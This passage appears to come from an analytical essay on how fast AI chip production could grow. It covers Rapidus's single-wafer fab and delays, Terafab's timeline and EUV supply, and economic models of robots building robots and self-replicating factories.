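Transport takes too little time to explain a cut from 120 days to 50. Schmidt and Rose allow nine minutes of transport per step. A lot in their ordinary fab goes through about 260 steps, excluding skipped measurements, so it spends about 39 hours in transport, or 9 percent of its cycle time. If the share is similar in a modern fab, instant transport would save about 11 of the 120 days.

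The grid's robots matter more for making small lots practical. Halving the lot size doubles the number of carriers to move, and cutting lots to two wafers multiplies it by twelve. Schmidt and Rose assume that the transport system keeps up, but warn that it might need a major redesign, and Rapidus's grid is an attempt at one. Most of the time saved, though, comes from the small lots themselves and from removing the furnaces.

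Chemistry also contributed to the speed at Trecenti. *Single-wafer manufacturing technologies in 300-mm wafer fab* (Ikeda, 2004) describes a fully automated line meant to reduce cycle time and the number of operators. But the company also reworked the manufacturing process to remove every long step, and developed new cleaning solutions to wash wafers quickly one at a time, since robots could not have made the old cleaning baths work faster.

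Without single-wafer processing, robots and better scheduling could save roughly 20 days in a fab whose 120-day cycle time is three times its processing time. Wafers in such a fab spend 80 days waiting. If quicker repairs, punctual deliveries and better scheduling made the flow a quarter less irregular, Kingman's formula implies that waiting would also fall by a quarter. The one-quarter figure is a guess, but even halving the irregularity would save only 40 days, well short of the 70 that Rapidus promises.

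Rapidus also plans to automate packaging. Chiang and Wang report in *Rapidus touts threefold boost in chipmaking speed over TSMC* that the company wants to combine it with wafer fabrication in a single operation, so finished wafers would not have to travel to another company and join its queue. Rambler's *Японская Rapidus запустит производство 2-нм чипов* says that no competitor offers automated packaging on site, but Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* compares the plan to the integrated approach of Intel and Samsung. Packaging machines elsewhere are already highly automated, so most of the time saved would come from avoiding the handover between companies. Rapidus's packaging lines are still pilots.

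### Rapidus's missed milestone

Rapidus has not started commercial production, so 50 days remains a target. It made working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, but UDN's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* relays a Bloomberg report that the company had still not combined them into a working SRAM cell. SRAM is the fast memory built into every processor. An advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, and even a tiny deviation in size can make one fail. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Rapidus had needed working cells by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule, and that it was still struggling with dust and particles in its cleanroom.

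Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, considers working memory cells considerably harder to make than working transistors. Rapidus responded that it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. Citing confidentiality, it declined to discuss technical details and neither confirmed nor denied the reported SRAM problem.

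On 3 December 2026 Rapidus changed its schedule. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that some chips will still go into production by March 2028, but others won't until the year ending March 2029 or later. A spokesperson said that AI was advancing so quickly that potential customers now wanted more demanding specifications. UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, relaying the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, instead attributes the change to technical difficulties. The two explanations are compatible, since a process that doesn't meet customers' specifications has a technical problem whether the process fell behind or the specifications rose.

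The delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI. Nikkei reports that the standard design kit, for uses such as cars and robots, could reach customers in early 2027, while the high-performance version will take until about 2028. A one-year delay equals the time saved on five 50-day wafer passes. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in steady volume since the summer of 2026, using the batch tools that Rapidus wants to replace. For a customer in a hurry, using TSMC's slower process is quicker than waiting for Rapidus's process to work.

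None of this shows whether single-wafer processing shortens the cycle, since a new company can fail to make memory cells with any kind of tool. If Rapidus reaches production, the useful numbers will be its yield and its average cycle time for ordinary lots in a nearly full fab. A nearly empty pilot line will be fast however it processes wafers, because u is small.

### The whole cycle

Saving 70 days would cut more than half of the 120-day total, but only about 6 percent of the 36 months that Ishimaru gives for the whole path from concept to shipment.

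Most chips go through the fab more than once before they ship in quantity. A typical project might make one set of wafers for the first samples, a second after correcting the faults, and a third for the first products. If the rest of the project has to wait for all three, the saving is 210 days, or 19 percent.

That is probably the upper end. Companies already pay to have prototype wafers rushed. If an ordinary fab can finish each of the two prototype passes in 60 days and Rapidus can do it in 15, those passes save 45 days each and the third saves 70. The total is 160 days, or about 15 percent of three years. Designers can also correct some faults by changing only the wiring in the upper layers. If the fab has kept a few half-finished wafers in reserve, the corrected chip doesn't need a full pass.

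The gains in design and server assembly also count. The table below divides the 36 months in a plausible way, though the exact split varies a lot between projects:

| Stage | Months now | Months with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification, up to tape-out | 18 | 9 |
| Three wafer passes | 12 | 5 |
| Bring-up, corrections and qualification | 5 | 5 |
| Packaging and server assembly | 1 | 0.5 |
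| Total | 36 | 19.5 |

The nine-month design time is the one OpenAI reported for its Jalapeño chip, and it matches the doubling of design speed that Rapidus hopes to get from AI agents. The wafer time assumes that Rapidus meets its 50-day target. The half month saved at the end comes mostly from finding faults faster during server tests. Robots like those in Nvidia's GB300 trial do jobs that take minutes, so doubling their speed would hardly change a schedule measured in months.

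Under these assumptions the cycle gets 46 percent shorter, which is close to Rapidus's goal of delivering chips in half the usual time. Of the 16.5 months saved, nine come from design, seven from the fab and half a month from assembly. If the fab keeps its batch tools and saves only the 20 days per pass estimated for robots and scheduling, its saving falls from seven months to two. The whole cycle then takes 24.5 months, about a third less than now, and most of the saving comes from software that designs chips.

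These savings overlap, so adding up every vendor's claim would overstate the total. For example, if better verification made the correction pass unnecessary, it would save four months of fab time today but less than two in a 50-day fab. A company that already has good verification therefore gains less from a fast fab, and vice versa.

The hardware cycle also includes the ramp-up from first shipment to volume use in data centres. For Rubin, the whole cycle probably takes a little over four years. Adding 12 months for the ramp-up makes the cycle 48 months now and 31.5 months with all the savings in the table, a cut of 34 percent.

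### The time that remains

After the savings, the share of the time to first shipment spent on the five months of bring-up, corrections and qualification rises from a seventh to a quarter. Even if design, wafer production and assembly became instant, those five months would limit a project to about seven times its current speed. Any further speedup would have to come from shortening the tests.

Bring-up begins when engineers switch on the first samples. They check the power supply, start the clocks, load the software and look for faults. AI agents could write tests, read logs and suggest causes for the faults day and night, so a large part of this work might get faster. But some faults appear only after the chip has run for hours, so the lab still has to run it that long to find them.

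Qualification tests whether chips will last for years. A common test keeps a sample of them hot and running for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The heat already speeds up ageing, so a short test can stand in for years of use. Hotter tests could be shorter still, but they might cause failures that would never happen in a data centre, or miss ones that would. Robots can load more chips into the ovens, which adds evidence but doesn't shorten the test. Customers could instead accept more risk, and perhaps use the chips while the test is still running.

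Yield learning may have more to gain. A fab changes part of its process, runs wafers, measures which chips work and uses the results to choose the next change. If wafers take 120 days to finish, a change to an early step can go through about three complete rounds in a year, compared with seven if they take 50 days. Many experiments need only part of the process and finish sooner, and fabs run many of them in parallel, but each round still has to wait for the results of the one before it.

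This is probably the best argument for Rapidus's approach. Single-wafer tools also let engineers try a different setting on each wafer, while a furnace treats 200 wafers the same way. The slow end of Rapidus's target for yield is six months. If faster learning cut the 12-month ramp-up in the earlier estimate to six months, the hardware cycle would fall from 48 months to 25.5. But the company has not yet published any yield figures.

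AI might also reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, which would help any fab, whether or not it processes wafers one at a time. Apart from measurement time, cutting the rounds from eight to four would save as much time as halving the wafer cycle time. Better and faster experiments would help the chip technology loop most, because every new manufacturing process starts with a low yield.

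### Small fabs for prototypes

Early in a project, getting a few sample chips within days can be more useful than getting thousands within months. Fab2, an American start-up formerly called Atomic Semi, wants to build small fabs that make prototypes quickly. Sam Zeloof, who made chips in a garage as a teenager, founded it with the processor designer Jim Keller.

A small fab can be fast because it gives up most of what makes a large one productive. It can leave its tools idle most of the time, and at 20 percent utilisation the queueing factor is only 0.25. It can move wafers one at a time and skip photomasks by drawing the pattern on each wafer with a beam. This saves the weeks of mask-making but takes far longer per wafer than projecting the whole pattern.

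Working on one wafer at a time shortens the cycle but limits output. By Little's law, a fab that finishes each wafer in five days this way makes six a month. Matching the 25,000 a month that Rapidus plans to make would take more than 4,000 such fabs, even if the wafers were the same size and equally advanced.

*Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes Japan's "minimal fab" project, which uses wafers half an inch across and tools less than 30 centimetres wide. The project aims for a fab that costs a thousandth as much as a conventional one, for products that customers need in great variety and small numbers. A half-inch wafer has an area of about 127 square millimetres, so it is too small for even one large AI processor die, which covers more than 800 square millimetres.

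A prototype also predicts the final product's performance only if both come from nearly the same process. A circuit made with larger, older transistors can show that an idea works, but its speed and power use are poor guides to those of a 2-nanometre version. The designers would have to lay out the circuit again with the large fab's design kit, then wait for samples from that fab anyway. They can also test most of the logic on reprogrammable hardware without making a chip. For an AI processor, a small fab would therefore eliminate few passes through the large one. Terafab's plan avoids this problem by putting prototyping and production in the same place.

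Small customers of large fabs usually share a set of masks and a wafer with other designs to spread the cost. Futurum says that TSMC schedules these shared runs around the needs of large customers, so a small customer's finished design may have to wait for the next run. Rapidus wants to give small customers their own full-size wafers, made on an advanced process. If it succeeds, it could offer them much of the speed of a prototype fab without the second transfer to production.

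A small fab is more useful for research on manufacturing itself. Someone testing a new material or etching recipe often needs only one simple device, and may want to change something after every attempt. Fifty quick attempts on small wafers could rule out most of the bad ideas before a large fab spends months on the rest. But a recipe that works on a small wafer may fail on one 300 millimetres across, where the gas and temperature have to stay even over an area more than 500 times as large.

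## Building more chip factories

Making many more AI chips requires more fabs, even if each wafer moves through production faster. Wei estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Robots on the site can shorten that time only when site work is causing the delay. Often the delay comes from something else, such as waiting for a permit or a chipmaking machine from the Netherlands.

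### From a field to a working fab

The chipmaker first has to find a site, and *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) describes the requirements. A fab can take up hundreds of acres, and it needs to be away from earthquake zones, highways and railways because vibration disturbs the tools. It uses around five million gallons of water a day and needs an uninterrupted supply of electricity. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's factory there shut down for weeks, and the company lost more than $270 million.

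The next step in building a fab is getting permits. In the United States, state and local governments issue most environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5 percent, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Some of the chemicals and gases used in a fab require special permits. An AI system could probably draft the applications in a day, but officials would still have to review them and hold public hearings.

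Builders then put up the shell, which accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the investment, and fit out the clean room inside it. The blogger damnang2 writes in *Terafab is bullshit* that a large fab takes 83,000 tons of steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and about 2,000 tools. Each tool has around 50 connections for power, gas, coolant and so on, which makes about 100,000 in all. To make them in 17 months, crews would have to finish about 200 a day.

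The tools arrive in pieces. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Engineers install each tool and then qualify it with test wafers. The fab can start to raise its yield only when the whole line works.

VerWey calculated how long 635 fabs on new sites took from the start of construction to the start of production, between 1990 and 2020:

| Region | Average days |
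|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Fabs took an overall average of 682 days to build, a little under two years, not counting permitting beforehand or the production ramp-up afterward. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Fabs built in the 2010s took an average of 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. Only 22 of the American projects date from the 2010s, and the averages do not adjust for how advanced each fab was.

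More recent figures show an even wider gap. A large fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to damnang2, who blames American permits, labour rules that make round-the-clock construction difficult, and a shortage of workers who have built a fab before. Robots could help with the labour rules and the worker shortage. But Taiwan already builds fabs in half the time without robots, so much of the American delay has little to do with the limits of human labour.

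### Steps that overlap

Chipmakers order tools long before the building is ready. Installation can start as soon as the building is ready and the tools have arrived.

Musk's Terafab project in Texas could receive its most complex tools at about the time its building is finished. SemiAnalysis expects the first phase to take 20 months to build, 17 to equip and six to ramp up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). Drone footage suggests that structural work began by early September 2026, so the building would be ready around May 2028. The project reportedly ordered equipment in April 2026, before it had announced a site. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said on X that the most complex tools can take two years to deliver and another year to qualify, according to Asianet Newsable. On that estimate, they would arrive in April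 2028, about a month before the building was ready.

Suppose construction robots halved the 20-month construction time. The building would be ready in July 2027, nine months before the most complex tools arrived. Crews could install the simpler tools in the meantime, which would save some time later, but the complex ones would still not pass qualification until about April 2029.

At the project's research fab in Austin, by contrast, the first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027, but SemiAnalysis does not expect the building to be finished until later that year. The machine, worth about $200 million, may therefore spend months in storage, and faster construction would let the fab produce its first wafers sooner.

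Cheaper construction would lower the cost of chips less than cheaper equipment or materials would. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts construction at 10 to 15 percent of the cost of making chips over a fab's lifetime, compared with about 35 percent for equipment and 25 percent for materials. Even if construction were free, chips would cost at most 15 percent less.

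### The queue for EUV machines

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. It intends to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028, to about 110, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company still expects to fall short of demand in both years. It is considering adding perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

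In September the standard machines were nearly sold out through 2027, according to KSL's *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Delivery takes more than a year from the order, and some customers are already asking about 2029 and 2030, according to Jacob (2026), *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*.

Robots might help ASML deliver machines sooner if they worked in its own plants, but not if they worked in its customers' fabs. Each machine takes months to assemble, and the company has trouble finding workers in the Netherlands, according to Jacobs in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*. But a plant that makes only one or two very complicated machines a week gives a robot little repetition to learn from, and a single missing part can stop final assembly whether people or robots are doing it. ASML is trying to shorten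 assembly and has started work on a second Dutch campus, whose first phase will not open until 2029. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not currently limiting production.

ASML can also raise the world's chip output by making each machine faster. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. For a chipmaker with 100 machines, speeding them all up by 13 percent would add as much capacity as 13 new machines, without taking up more clean-room space. ASML already sells speed upgrades for machines already in use. These gains come from engineering research, so AI could contribute to them well before robots can build a fab.

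### Memory, packaging and power

Memory is another scarce input, and increasing its supply also takes new fabs. Samsung can process an estimated 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the kind of memory that AI chips use. SK Hynix can process about 550,000 and wants to reach a million by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Only part of this output can become the high-bandwidth stacks that sit next to an AI processor. Maintenance robots could get somewhat more from the existing tools, but a large increase requires more tools. ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 percent this year, so memory makers are competing with TSMC for the same supplier's machines.

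Packaging capacity is easier to add than fab capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab* estimates that each phase of an advanced packaging plant costs $2 billion to $3.5 billion, while a memory fab costs at least $20 billion. A packaging shortage, such as the CoWoS shortage of 2023 and 2024, calls for more machines and floor space rather than more dexterous robots.

By VerWey's figures, an advanced fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, or roughly 60 megawatts at average American consumption. Built In reports that Terafab would need 10 gigawatts at full scale, more than 150 times as much. Its builders plan to build gas-fired power stations and install large batteries on the site. Robots could perhaps help with the installation, but the turbines and transformers have to come from factories elsewhere. Tesla makes its own grid batteries, though its production for 2027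 is nearly sold out, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

### What Terafab is supposed to make

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 as a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX, which now also owns the AI company xAI. According to Manufacturing Dive, he said his companies would buy all the chips Samsung, TSMC and Micron could make for them, but that these suppliers were only comfortable expanding at a rate "much less than we would like". The suppliers are at least partly being cautious, since a chipmaker that builds too many fabs still has to pay for them if demand falls. A customer that builds its own fab takes on this risk instead.

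The plan puts logic chips, memory, photomasks, packaging and testing in one building. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* describes one chip for running AI models in Tesla's cars and its Optimus humanoid robots, and a more powerful one for AI satellites. The satellite chip can withstand conditions in space and runs hotter than chips on Earth, so the satellite needs a smaller radiator. Musk guesses that roughly a quarter of the computing capacity will go to Optimus and three-quarters to spacecraft.

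The name comes from the target of making enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of electric power. In March, Musk estimated the world's output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year, or 2 percent of that target. He expects most of the chips to go into space because there isn't enough power for them on the ground.

In August the companies chose a site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion, and SpaceX expects it to create at least 3,000 jobs, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Musk calls it the first of ten phases. The application for a state tax break, included in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), describes up to four phases costing $55 billion to $119 billion in total, with further expansion possible. Each phase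 could make chips on its own, and the company would decide after finishing one whether to build the next. State documents project construction of the second phase from 2029 to 2031 and of a fourth in 2035 and 2036, so the expansion would take a decade even if it stays on schedule.

Terafab has told equipment makers informally that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory. A simple estimate suggests that this would not be enough for a terawatt. If the remaining 300,000 wafers a month each held 60 large processor dies, and every die worked and drew a kilowatt, a year's output would come to

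300,000 × 12 × 60 × 1 kW ≈ 216 GW

That is about ten times Musk's figure for the world's current output, but only about a fifth of a terawatt.

Under the same plan, Terafab would need about 84 EUV machines. This assumes that a logic wafer takes 25 EUV exposures and a memory wafer five, and that each machine runs at 260 wafers an hour for 70 percent of the time. Each machine would then make about 131,000 of the 11 million exposures required each month. Real machines often run below their rated speed, so Terafab would probably need more than 84. ASML could supply that many over several years, but 84 is almost its entire planned output for 2027, and every other chipmaker wants machines too.

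Terafab's budget looks small for its goals. The first phase costs less than a single TSMC fab in Arizona, though it covers memory and packaging as well as logic chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the full plan's memory fabs alone would cost $240 billion or more, twice the top of the range in the tax application.

### Intel, TSMC and the missing memory process

A company can buy a building and tools, but it also needs a manufacturing process, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has ever made chips. Intel joined the project in April 2026 to help "refactor silicon fab technology". Moorhead noted in August that no regulatory filing had set out the contracts, the licences or who would pay for what.

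In October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Terafab was also talking to TSMC, which would not license its technology but might help with construction and maintenance in return for space. TSMC says it has to run any fab it is involved in. Musk has ruled that out but might rent part of the building to TSMC, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

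Using Intel's process saves Terafab many years of research but ties its schedule to Intel's. Intel doesn't plan to start high-volume production on the process, 14A, until the second half of 2028. If Musk's dates hold, Terafab will reach high volume at about the same time as Intel, despite being new to chipmaking.

Terafab has not named a process for making memory chips, which account for about 70 percent of its planned wafers. A Taiwanese company may provide technical help, and in August Tesla advertised for an engineer to develop DRAM.

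### Whether volume production in 2028 is realistic

On a call with investors on 20 October 2026, Musk said Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars" on the date (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) gives the target as the third or fourth quarter and calls the timeline "highly aspirational". It adds that the Austin research fab should produce a first test chip around the second quarter of 2027. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, the target for volume production was the end of 2028, if everything went well.

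SemiAnalysis expects both fabs to take longer:

| Milestone | Musk's target | SemiAnalysis's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Austin research fab processes wafers | Test chip around June 2027 | Around the start of 2028 |
| Grimes County fab starts operating | — | Late 2029 |
| Grimes County fab reaches volume | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Musk's target allows about 27 months between the first structural work in September 2026 and volume production. A fab built in VerWey's worldwide average of 682 days would start production in July 2028, leaving a few months to ramp up to volume. One built in the American average time for the 2010s would start in March 2029, after the target date. Most of the fabs in those averages were also much simpler than one for 14A.

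Equipment is the other difficulty. If the most complex tools take two years to arrive and one to qualify, even those ordered in April 2026 will miss the target by several months. Musk said in October that ASML and other suppliers had brought their deliveries forward. That addresses the delivery time in Moorhead's point, but not the year of qualification after the tools arrive.

The tax filing also suggests late deliveries. TeraFab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* lists $10.4 billion of first-phase investment in one of the site's two school districts, and the project company expects to put 63 percent of that into service in 2028. If tools arrived in the middle of that year, the company would have only months to qualify them before volume production was due.

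Terafab's buyers have been in a hurry. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın Terafab projesi “ışık hızında” ilerliyor* reports that they contacted one supplier on a public holiday and wanted a price by Monday, but said little about what the chips would be. In November they visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within a few months. One toolmaker called the deadline unreasonable but promised to try, according to *TeraFab, il team di Musk vola in Giappone per ordinare le attrezzature* (2026).

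A customer with enough money and persistence can probably get machines early. But while ASML is sold out, getting a machine to Terafab sooner delays another chipmaker's order, unless ASML makes more machines. This would help Musk without adding to the world's supply of AI chips, which is what matters for the chip production loop. Meanwhile, his companies are still buying from Nvidia and plan to switch on a cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin GPUs by the end of June 2027.

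The Austin test chip will provide the first real evidence. It is an SRAM chip, a type of memory that Rapidus has had a lot of trouble with. If the first EUV machine doesn't arrive until mid-2027, a chip finished in June could hardly be made with it, because wafers enter the fab weeks or months before the chips are finished. The test chip would then have to use older lithography, so it would provide little evidence about Terafab's ability to run 14A.

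### Making, testing and revising in one place

Musk wants a single site so that engineers can correct the masks after each test and "just keep looping it" (quoted in Built In). The tax application also promises shorter production cycles and faster design iteration. *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026) reports a goal of cutting chip development from 6–9 months to a few weeks. Designing an advanced chip usually takes much longer than nine months, so these figures presumably refer to one round of testing and correction.

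Shipping takes up a small part of each round of making and testing a chip. If a round takes 180 days and includes three journeys of three days each, from the mask shop to the fab, then to the packaging plant and the test lab, putting every step on a single site saves nine days, or 5 percent. Avoiding the queues at each company might save several more weeks. A company that owns every step can also put its own experiments first, and its engineers can share data that separate firms would keep secret.

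The wafers still have to go through the fab. At Trecenti's record pace of 0.23 days per layer, a chip with 80 layers would take about 18 days, so completing a round in a few weeks would require near-record speed on a far harder process. That schedule is more plausible for small corrections to the upper wiring, which don't need a full pass through the fab.

Terafab will also start on two sites, with research in Austin and volume production in Grimes County. A recipe that works on the research fab's tools will need checking, and possibly adjusting, on the production tools. This step is normal in the industry, but it means the tightest loop will at first produce only experimental chips.

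### The automation in Terafab's plans

None of the time savings in Musk's description of the loop depends on robots. The first-phase equipment list has only one line on automation, "Robotics and automated material handling systems (AMHS)". In the chip industry, AMHS usually means the ceiling vehicles and carriers that modern fabs already have.

Terafab's staffing plans are also fairly ordinary and do not suggest a factory without workers. The 3,000 jobs are for engineers, technicians and plant operators, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). That is about 180 jobs per billion dollars of investment, compared with about 90 in TSMC's earlier plan for three Arizona fabs. The comparison is rough because Terafab includes packaging and testing, which need more people.

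These plans include Optimus robots as a use for the chips, but not as workers in the fab. Musk may well want to change that. Tesla began making the robots at its Fremont plant in October 2026, expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, and intends them first for dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock industrial jobs. But the equipment orders and the foundations in Grimes County come before any of those robots could help.

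## Robots that build robots and factories

In the longer-term forecast, robots build new chip factories and more robots. Today, a company that wants to run twice as many machines usually needs more people to operate, repair and supply them, so the size of the workforce limits production. If machines did all the work of making machines, including mining the materials and constructing the buildings, that limit would disappear. If a factory and each of its copies could build another copy every year, the number of factories would double annually, and one factory would become 1,024 after ten years.

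### Growth without more workers

The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what this would do to an economy. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if the machines never got any better. Automating research alone has a less certain effect, which depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In their simplest model,

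output = A × machines + B × workers

Here B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is how many new machines one machine can build in a year. When machines are plentiful enough, the workers' part hardly matters, and the number of machines grows each year by

growth rate = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines and d is the share of machines that wear out. Suppose a machine can build half of another one in a year, 60 percent of output goes into new machines and a tenth of them wear out. The growth rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, or 20 percent a year, and the number of machines doubles in a little under four years. In rich countries, the technology that makes workers more productive has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If engineers also improved the machines until A reached 1, growth would rise to 50 percent a year.

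The most important assumption is that machines can replace workers, not just make them more productive. Economists' estimates suggest that in today's economy, machines mostly complement workers rather than replace them. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work in making a robot, the same workforce could make at most 20 times as many robots as before, however many machines were added.

Trammell and Korinek show that the number of machines can grow rapidly even if robots replace workers only in making machines, buildings and other capital goods. This would be enough for AI hardware to grow rapidly. People might still do most of the work in shops and hospitals, and consumption could grow much more slowly.

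The owners of the machines also have to keep reinvesting. Trammell and Korinek expect them to, because the return on new machines would be high. Natural resources are a more serious limit, since robots cannot make more land. If resources keep a fixed share of income, long-run growth is

growth rate = rate of technological progress ÷ (1 − c)

where c is the share of income that goes to things people can accumulate, such as machines. At today's share of about a third, 1 percent of technological progress a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines did all the work and resources took 5 percent of income, c would be 95 percent and growth would be 20 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the actual resource share below 5 percent and not noticeably rising. That figure describes an economy of today's size, however, and they accept that resources could become a tighter limit after a long period of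 rapid growth.

### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates how fast robots could come to build more robots and factories. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots take over the physical work and factories run without people. In the third, atomic-scale machines do the building, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do. The third stage is by far the most speculative, and the chip production loop needs only the second.

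The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. Forethought estimates that robots able to make more robots could at first double their number in about a year, using today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them. One of its two methods compares what factories produce with what their equipment is worth. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of physical capital, so they would need about two years to replace their own capital. Forethought thinks AI control could make this two to four times faster. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that.

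The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts a day at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot population would also need new factories, and today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of building one. Including the cost of new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineering might halve that.

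Both methods are probably too optimistic for chipmaking. Fabs already run day and night, and TSMC is already one of the best-run manufacturers in the world, so much of the gain would not apply there. The second method also values a robot's work at today's wages, but the price of manual work might well fall if robots became plentiful. Forethought's conclusions also vary, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over a decade, the number of robots would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, but only tenfold if it doubled every three years.

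The doubling time could also shrink. Products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them, and in the economy as a whole, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If robots cost half as much, the same effort makes twice as many, and their number grows twice as fast. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years instead of nine. Forethought thinks robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of their growth rate. It suggests the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, but it bases this on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which is weak evidence about factories.

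Forethought expects all this to start later than the software loop and to go more slowly at first. A newly trained AI model can run as millions of copies almost immediately, while making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. Robot technology has also been improving more slowly than AI software. Forethought guesses that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

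These estimates treat robots, factories and tools as a single category of equipment that gets cheaper as a whole. Forethought acknowledges that if one type improved much more slowly than the others, it could slow progress in the rest.

### Closure and the lunar factory

Engineers studied how robots could build robots and factories long before humanoid robots became a business. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, includes a design for a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" with robots for mining, paving and assembly, a chemical plant, workshops and solar panels. The robots would spend a year setting up the factory, which would then turn lunar soil into 100 tons of new equipment a year, enough for another seed.

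By the end of the tenth working year, there would be 512 seeds. If all the seeds worked together on one copy at a time instead of each making its own, there would be more than 12,000, because each new seed could start helping sooner. Two seeds would finish the next copy in half a year, three would finish another in a third of a year, and so on.

A system of robots that builds more robots and factories depends on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. It has to make enough of every kind of part, and make them fast enough. It also needs its own energy supply and a way to control the work. *Are self replicating machines feasible* states that full closure includes making all the tools that make the parts, which is much harder than making the parts alone.

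If the factory cannot make ball bearings, its designers can add a bearing machine, but that machine may contain other parts the factory cannot make. Suppose the original design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.9 new kinds. The first 1,000 kinds require 900 more, those require another 810, and the total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. If the average were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

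The last few percent of materials are also the hardest to obtain. The NASA team compared three mixes of chemical elements for the factory. With each mix, the factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of equipment. To get all of them, a factory using 18 elements would need to process 45 kilograms, and one using the 84 elements of American industry would need to process almost 3,000. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 percent on the Moon and import the rest.

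Engineers call the imported items "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that the human body needs but cannot make. Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Friedman's explanation that chips top everyone's list because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Chips are also light, so they are among the cheapest things to send to the Moon. The book also describes a later lunar design that controls its robots with relays and vacuum tubes instead of chips. That would not work for robots that run modern AI models.

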